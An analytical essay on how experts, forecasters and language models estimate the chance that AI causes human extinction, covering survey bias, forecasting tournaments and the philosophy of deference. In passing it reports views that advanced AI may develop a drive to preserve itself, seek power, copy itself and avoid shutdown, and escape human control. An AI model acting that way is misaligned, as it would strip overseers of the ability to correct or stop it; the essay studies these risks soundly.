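About nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than others, the survey overstates how common their view is. The table shows how much more likely they would have to be to reply to produce a given overstatement. It assumes that 10% of all the researchers replied and that 51% of those who did gave a probability of at least 10%.

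| True share of researchers who would say at least 10% | Response rate among them | Response rate among the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 13% | 8% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 20% | 6.5% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 51% | 5.4% | 9.4 |

The median of 10% is sensitive to response bias. If worried researchers were just 5% more likely to reply than the others, the true median would be below 10%. The bias would have to be far larger for only one in ten researchers to be worried, with half of the worried researchers replying compared with about one in twenty of the others.

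Grace doubts that the bias is anywhere near that large, mostly because of details from the 2023 round, in which 15% of those invited took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents got about $50, which gave people with no strong opinion a reason to take part. Extinction first came up on the third page, and about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest.

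She also checked whether AI safety enthusiasts had dominated the sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave high numbers, removing them would only shift the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was still 5%. The median was also 5% among people who had given the subject little or very little thought.

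The biases that AI Impacts could measure were small and didn't all shift the results in the same direction. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey why they had done so. Only 12 answered, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

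This evidence is good support for a median of 5% in 2023. It is weaker support for 10% in 2024, because a smaller share of those surveyed replied and the result was so close to the threshold.

Stronger self-selection can produce a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% among people who were asked nearly the same question before an event at Harvard University. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for two more years, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are also very different from researchers who publish at a conference.

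The AI Impacts sample is probably also missing many researchers at the leading AI companies, because they publish less and less at the six venues and so fewer of them received invitations. They may know things that the others don't. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use. If so, academics will be judging AI by weaker systems than company staff use. We can't tell from this whether including more company staff would raise or lower the median.

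### Whether the question invites alarm

Some critics argue in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey helps create the worry it reports by asking about extinction in these terms. They also object to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with its resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. In their view, the movement's interest in speculative futures draws attention away from the harm AI already does to privacy, labour rights and people who face discrimination.

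Grace replies that half of the respondents in 2023 saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. Another question in the survey makes the charge partly testable. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

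In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median for the extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general question. The lower mean is surprising because this question assumes high-level machine intelligence, which should, if anything, raise the risk. So the critics seem to be right that asking about catastrophe by itself produces higher numbers. But the difference comes mainly from people who give high answers, and the middle of the distribution hardly changes.

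In a 2023 experiment that Grace discusses, Ezra Karger and colleagues told one group about rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual kind of question. Perhaps people who write 5% mean a tiny probability and don't know how to express it.

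Grace doubts this. Someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many respondents gave far more than 5%. She also expects that people who have thought hard about the subject would have noticed if their number was absurdly high, yet respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. As far as she knows, nobody has replicated the effect. Her points make it unlikely that 5% is a clumsy way of writing "almost zero", but both formats could still influence the answer, with percentages raising it and lightning strikes lowering it.

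She responds to the suspicion that AI Impacts wants to please its funders by saying that money for such work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. That is a reasonable defence against deliberate distortion, but it doesn't show that people who worry about extinction would choose the same questions as people who don't.

Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. Researchers' answers can depend a lot on wording, even on subjects closer to their work. In 2024, they expected high-level machine intelligence by 2042 but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every job. She still thinks the extinction figures are useful. People used to say that nobody working in AI was worried, and many researchers sincerely giving more than a trivial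 probability is enough to refute that.

### What researchers worry about most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" without suggesting any risks. The team, from University College London, read the answers and sorted them by hand (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

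These answers are consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can believe that AI might cause extinction and still worry more about other harms. AI Impacts found the same pattern in its own 2024 round, where 83% of researchers thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

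Still, extinction would be so much worse than fake videos that someone who firmly believed it had a 10% chance of happening might be expected to mention it first. The 3% suggests that many researchers who write down 10% either don't believe it very firmly or mean something milder than extinction.

The UCL survey has its own weaknesses. Grace, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, points out that only 4% of the people invited replied and that the team left out about a fifth of the completed surveys. Participants also answered in the summer of 2024, before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding.

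More recent evidence is limited. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not plausible at all. The sample is too small to show whether opinion has changed since 2024, particularly as "plausible" could mean 5% to one person and 60% to another.

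### Tools and agents

To find out why researchers disagree so much, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and got 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge.

He asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements and found that the answers formed two groups. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that anyone can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they want more caution. People divide in the same way when they pick a reference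 class for AI, with some treating it as a technology and others as a rival species.

The groups differ in their tendencies but are not sharply divided. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these shares total 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

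Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety ideas, including instrumental convergence, which generalizes Carlsmith's point that power helps with most objectives. Many respondents didn't know it, although Field's figures are inconsistent. He reports in his abstract that 21% had heard of it, but his table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that good communication should start by explaining them.

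That would help if ignorance explained their lack of concern, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may come first. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more often than people who don't, but few would attribute the sceptics' disbelief to ignorance. A job in AI safety or friends who talk about it could also produce both the knowledge and the concern. Field's recruitment probably explains some of the link, because most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people who had already chosen to work on the problem.

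There were also very few safety researchers, probably only seven, since their average score on each of the nine statements is a whole number of sevenths.

An experiment could separate cause from effect. Field ran a small one, asking participants for their views before and after they read one of four randomly assigned texts, which included a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. With fewer than 30 people per text, he could have detected only large changes, and reading a brief passage is very different from years of reading. The much bigger AI Impacts survey gives little reason to expect a large effect, since people who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else.

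### Staff of the AI companies

After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The interviews seem to fill the gap left by the AI Impacts survey. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly half and compared it to a coin toss, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site SMARTmania. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance was at least 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he called this number "ridiculously high". He meant that the danger was unacceptable, not that his estimate was wrong.

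Palisade doesn't present the interviews as a survey. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews but published only 12. Only one of those 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic, and he had left. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, who accused the companies of gambling with people's lives.

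Because the interviewees were selected this way, the interviews can't show what the typical employee believes. If only 30 of a company's 1,000 researchers put the probability of extinction at 10% or more and the rest put it near zero, an interviewer looking for worried people could still fill several series like this one. The same interviews would also be possible if 800 were worried. The interviews do show that some people with direct experience of the most advanced systems give high estimates, and that such views aren't confined to former employees with a grievance. Nanda, for example, still works at Google DeepMind and says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk.

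### Asking language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, using its 2023 wording. He asked each model five times, without web access, and compared the results with the answers of the 1,321 researchers who had received the same question.

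| | 241 language models | 1,321 researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Researchers disagreed five times as much as the models did. Newer models disagreed even less, although their estimates were no higher. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate but raised the upper end of the range it gave. When Kauk had the models choose the most likely cause from a list of four, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

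The models' close agreement on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question alone, because the models' answers aren't independent. Developers train them on much of the same text, including published surveys and newspaper articles about p(doom), and then adjust how they answer with similar methods. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He thinks the 10% is probably an average of what people have written, shaped by that later training.

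The published median for this exact question was 5%, so the models aren't simply repeating it. Half of them came out before March 2026, too early to have learned the fourth round's 10%. But 10% was already a common figure in public discussion, for example as the lower end of Hinton's range.

A standard formula gives an idea of how much shared sources reduce the value of agreement. Let n be the number of estimates and ρ the average correlation between their errors. If the estimates are about equally accurate, then averaging them is worth as much as averaging

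n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 241 models are worth about 9.6 independent estimates. With 0.5, they are worth 2. Nobody knows the real correlation, and the narrow spread can't reveal it, because an error that all the models share doesn't make them disagree. If human writing about AI overstates the risk, they will overstate it together.

Kauk also considers whether models are beginning to know something about their own abilities, so that the more capable ones give better-informed answers. This could explain the higher figures from expensive models, but those models could also have absorbed more of the expert discussion. He suggests withholding published estimates from the training data to see whether the figures change. Until somebody does that, a forecaster who has already taken the researchers' surveys into account should hardly change her estimate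 because of the models, since most of the information in their answers comes from people whose views she has already counted.

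## Gathering estimates from forecasters

Few AI researchers have a record of predicting how the technology will affect the world, so people also consult skilled forecasters, hoping that skill at judging probabilities carries over from one subject to another. Most of these forecasters know much less about AI than the researchers do.

The best evidence for that skill comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anybody in 2013. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won, and its most accurate members became known as superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, claims that the superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than each rival team's.

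### What a good record covers

The questions looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts, and the organizers graded the answers with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the original version of the score is

2(p − x)²,

where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. One result reveals little about her, but over hundreds of questions careless forecasters end up with worse scores than careful ones.

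The method works because the events were fairly common, with sensible answers between 10% and 90%. It would be little help in choosing between two people who put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and 3%. If extinction happened, the second person would score better, but no one would be left to calculate the scores. If humanity survived, they would score 0.00003 and 0.0018, a difference too small to rank them by. Survival is also only about 1.03 times as likely on the lower forecast as on the higher one, so it would hardly favour either person.

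A forecaster could show her accuracy on other unlikely events, but she would need a great many questions to show that she can tell a 3% chance from a 0.38% chance, because events with a 3% chance happen about three times in a hundred and events with a 0.38% chance less than once. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, says there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates, or to events unlike those in their experience.

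### Bets that nobody can collect

Betting markets are another common source of probabilities. If a contract pays $1 when some event happens, and traders think the event has a 30% chance, the contract should sell for about 30 cents. This doesn't work for extinction. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worthless even to a trader who is 90% sure that it will, because she won't be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if AI doesn't kill everyone pays out in every future where someone is alive to collect, so the prices would imply a risk near zero whatever the traders believed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that trophies and reputations fail as incentives for the same reason.

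Two people can still bet on extinction if the sceptic pays first. Suppose she gives a believer $100 today, and he promises to repay $200 in ten years if they are both alive. He gains if the world ends before then, but he might also accept because he needs cash and thinks 7% a year is a fair rate for a loan. A 3% chance of extinction within the decade should add only about 0.3 percentage points to that yearly rate, so the terms he accepts would depend more on his finances than on his beliefs about AI.

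*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predictions that can be checked without waiting to see whether humans go extinct. Each forecaster gives her own probability and predicts what the other forecasters will say. The organizers compare her prediction with the others' actual answers. If she expects the others to study the question carefully and answer honestly, her best way to predict their answers is to study it carefully too.

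That reasoning fails if a forecaster thinks the others share a mistake. If she believes the risk is 20% and knows that her colleagues all say 0.4%, she gets the best score by predicting 0.4% for them. She can enter 20% as her own estimate, but being right about it doesn't raise her score.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate and biology. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, debated in teams, revised their numbers and wrote up their teams' main arguments. The institute paid for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve within a few years and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. It used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030.

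The organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would produce estimates both groups could accept. The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports for AI. Here, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes cases in which up to 5,000 people survive.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
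| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and for extinction by 2030 it was 200 times as high. The two groups were closer on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by 2100 by its median for catastrophe suggests a probability of about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, though these figures are rough because medians don't divide exactly. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would cause a catastrophe in the first place.

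Several teams discussed how hard it would be to kill everyone. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. Worried participants replied that an AI might make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing another goal, and that it would need to succeed only once.

In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. These forecasts weren't limited to extinction caused by AI, but they suggest that the groups disagree partly about when the danger would come, and are closer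 on the eventual risk than the figures for 2100 imply.

Participants hardly changed their minds over four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory requires. They think it is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

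The overestimate is fair evidence of bias. The long-run forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from superintelligence in 2045 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

People with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the best-scoring fifth of experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%. These low estimates deserve extra weight if people who are good at predicting their colleagues are also good at predicting the world, and there is some evidence that they are for short-range questions. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They were no better at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group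 who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

### Complaints from the participants

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought the organizers had spread the persuasion "too thinly over 59 questions" by asking each participant to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about the few most important points, such as when an unaligned AI would become dangerous and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He met nobody with much expertise in machine learning, and he couldn't persuade sceptics that the recent progress was more than hype.

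People who disagreed with him about AI had similar complaints. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, a sceptical participant said that most of the worried people he met knew machine learning only superficially. Another said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. A biology expert admitted that on AI he "just went with what everyone else was predicting". That is a sensible way to get a good reciprocal score, but it adds no information to the median. Damien Laird doubted that comment threads were adequate for such a complicated subject and had wanted to set up calls.

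The experts may also have been atypical. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

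These complaints help to explain why the argument failed to change minds, but they don't show which group was wrong, since shallow discussion would fail to persuade either optimists or pessimists who were mistaken.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's forecasts. (It counts 172 in all, presumably because it treats different dates and parts of a question separately.) It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

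Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The experts were more accurate on AI questions, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

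| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each line, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, because the same advance in language models contributed to all four, so the experts' true advantage is probably much closer to the factor for a single line.

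The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress counts against their extinction estimates, particularly for near dates, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But it doesn't prove that those estimates were too low. Expecting powerful AI sooner raises only the first factor in the total, the chance that somebody builds it in time. A forecaster who was wrong about AI's performance on a mathematics test could still be right that superintelligence would leave people alive. The forecasters also didn't underestimate progress in every technology, since both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

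The institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. This offers little help to anyone hoping to settle the matter by adopting the best forecasters' estimates. The test was weak, though, since accuracy about carbon capture may have little to do with judgement about AI, and the groups' overall scores were close together.

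Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or things that change slowly, which both rules predict well.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule.

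### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

The tournament had left little time for AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on that subject alone in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating with eleven people who were worried about AI. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, and the typical worried participant put in 31. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarizes the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

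The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, its median went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't the reason they changed their estimates.

The participants had been chosen because they disagreed, so neither median represents what forecasters or AI experts in general believe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had referred some of the worried group, and others came through the effective altruism movement. The project is more useful for testing explanations of the disagreement. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to be the cause.

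The organizers asked everyone to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, preferably by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would become less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding.

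Among their other leading cruxes, sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and about seeing an AI seek power in harmful ways, while the worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research. AI's effect on the economy in the next few years mattered little to either group.

The institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the typical pair. That sounds like stubbornness, but consistent beliefs require something like it:

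P(catastrophe) ≥ P(event) × P(catastrophe given the event)

The right-hand side includes only catastrophes that occur along with the event, so it can't exceed the total probability of catastrophe. A sceptic must therefore think that any event that would greatly raise her estimate is unlikely. If she puts catastrophe at 0.12% and gives METR's finding a 10% chance, she can't raise her estimate above 1.2% when METR reports it. To raise it to 20%, she must now give the finding at most a 0.6% chance.

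The groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population, or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

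Most of the disagreement about the risk by 2100 concerns what happens after AI becomes very capable. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what humans did to less intelligent species. The two groups disagree about AI because they chose different reference classes, and no test of a language model before 2030 is likely to settle which choice is right. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

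### The newest figures

In 2025 the institute began asking a larger group of experts for forecasts every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 people from industry, universities and policy work. Its ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the expert medians for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

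| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional, so to get a total, a reader has to decide how likely each kind of progress is, including anything in between. If she gave rapid progress a 25% chance and treated everything else as slow, her total for 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

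The institute gives probabilities for a catastrophe but not for extinction. If 18–25% of catastrophes ended in extinction, as the medians from 2022 suggest, the 10% probability of catastrophe under rapid progress would imply about a 2% probability of extinction. The 18–25% share is a guess, because it comes from different people answering a different question, and it might well be higher if AI were as capable as the best humans by 2030.

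In 2022 the AI experts in the tournament put the probability of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, with no assumption about AI progress. The new panel's experts give a lower probability even if progress is rapid. The institute recruited different people this time, and the earlier group was small and drew heavily on the effective altruism community, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. A forecaster comparing the two figures learns at least as much about who was recruited as about AI.

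A forecaster can think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and still expect it to cause serious harm. The panel's superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

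In March 2026, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website where anybody can enter predictions, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that coming from AI. The AI figure is close to the tournament experts' 3% and about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Hadshar lists a Metaculus figure of 1.9% for AI extinction by 2100 from the time of the tournament, so the estimate seems to have risen, though the questions may have been worded differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, estimates of AI catastrophe on the site had already risen from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

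Metaculus users are self-selected, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that the site is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk, which would make its estimate too high. But the scoring pushes the estimate down, because users compete for points they can enjoy only if humanity survives. A user who wants points should therefore enter a probability near zero, whatever she believes.

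## Deciding whom to defer to and how far

Suppose a woman who has worked through the arguments puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 60%. She then meets people who have read the same papers just as carefully and put it at 5%. She is deferring to them if she moves towards 5% because they believe it, but not if she changes her estimate because one of them pointed out a mistake in her reasoning.

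People defer to doctors and pilots all the time and seldom regret it. Deferring on AI extinction is harder, because the people a reader might defer to disagree with one another as much as they disagree with the reader.

### When equally informed people disagree

The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who each work out in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. Both are usually right, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, since neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake.

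Adam Elga, another philosopher, defends a general rule for such cases, called the equal weight view. When you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have expected to be before working on the question, had you known how the disagreement would arise. If the other person is a peer, someone as likely as you to get the question right, that confidence is 50%. People usually apply this rule to probabilities by averaging them. With equal weights, the woman at 60% would move to 32.5% after meeting one peer at 5%, and to 10.5% after meeting nine such peers.

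On Christensen's view, she can't discount someone who says 5% by claiming they must have misunderstood the argument, because a reason to discount someone has to be independent of the reasoning in dispute. She may discount a person who skipped half the reading, or an absurd answer, such as a friend's claim that each diner owes $450 when the whole table spent less than that. But plenty of careful people have arrived at 5%, and plenty at 60%, so neither is absurd in that way.

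Elga's rule is less demanding than it looks. He points out that people who disagree about one contested question often disagree about many related ones, so they may never have regarded each other as peers. This is common in disagreements about AI. Someone at 5% who expects AI to remain a tool will probably also expect that people can switch it off, and the woman at 60% may think he is wrong about both. If they count as peers only people who share most of their views, each will find few at the other's estimate.

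Thomas Kelly objects that averaging two people's estimates ignores the evidence they disagree about. Under the equal weight view, two people who both reasoned badly could arrive at a reasonable estimate just by meeting halfway. On Kelly's total evidence view, someone who estimates a 60% chance of extinction when her peers estimate 5% should weigh both the original arguments and her peers' disagreement. If the arguments do support 60%, she should stay closer to 60% than to 5%, but if she misjudged them, she should move most of the way down. Kelly accepts that agreement among enough independent peers can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

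This seems right as an account of what makes a belief reasonable, but it doesn't help her much. She already thinks the arguments support 60%, and she would think so whether or not she had misjudged them.

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) describes the position of Richard Foley, who gives more weight to self-trust. Foley thinks it is reasonable to be influenced by strangers even without evidence that they are reliable, because you trust your own faculties and theirs are similar. When their opinion conflicts with yours, though, you start with more reason to trust yourself. The woman could therefore stay near 60% unless she learned that the others were better placed to judge. Her peers could stay near 5% for the same reason. Neither side would then learn anything from the disagreement, even though it shows that at least one of them has made a large error.

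### Epistemic modesty and its critics

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes further than the equal weight view and argues that people should usually prefer the consensus of experts to their own convictions. One example is day trading, where trusting your own hunches can lose you money. On this view, the woman whose estimate is 60% would treat it as one opinion among many, and give it little weight if the others know more.

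Yudkowsky argued the opposite the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He agrees that you shouldn't expect to beat the stock market, since anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. But many institutions offer no such reward for correcting mistakes. He thought the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years, at great cost to the country, and that the people who set its policy had little to gain from changing it. An outsider could therefore judge the policy better than the bank did.

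In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a defender of modesty reduces Yudkowsky's position to the claims that in many cases experts do badly enough for a sensible outsider to do better, and that outsiders can reliably identify these cases. The defender thinks the record doesn't support the second claim. Yudkowsky took his argument about Japan from a recognized authority, so it hardly shows an outsider beating the experts. Another of his examples is a medical treatment tried on one patient, and he reports backing a dissenting theory of nutrition that didn't work out. The defender counts early concern about AI as the one big success of Yudkowsky's circle.

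Yudkowsky's supporters answered that new ideas take decades to spread through a field, so experts may reject a good argument because they haven't absorbed it. That does happen, but people with bad arguments can say the same thing. Lewis's side thinks people more often err by relying too much on their own reasoning, while Yudkowsky thinks they more often overcorrect when they try to be humble.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis of institutions applies quite well to estimates of AI extinction risk. Researchers don't make money from giving an accurate probability of extinction or lose their jobs over a bad one, so their estimates lack the pressure that keeps stock prices sensible. This gives the woman a reason to trust experts less, but not to trust herself more, because she faces no such pressure either.

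A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of Lewis's essay, asks what a modest person should do if experts on knowledge reject modesty. Deferring to them would mean giving up the rule that told her to defer. Elga answers a similar problem for the equal weight view by exempting the rule itself, arguing that any coherent method has to trust itself. The puzzle is awkward for anyone who wants to defer about everything, but a person can consistently defer about biology without deferring about when to defer.

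### Choosing experts without being one

Both Lewis and Elga need a way to tell who the experts or peers are. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal calls this an exceptionally difficult time for an ordinary person to follow AI, since smart people disagree about whether the danger is serious or nonsense. The commentator Richard Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with the researchers' numbers, in a discussion of an essay by the economist Scott Sumner on judging p(doom) from outside the field. Sumner's essay includes a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the later survey, from December 2024, a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

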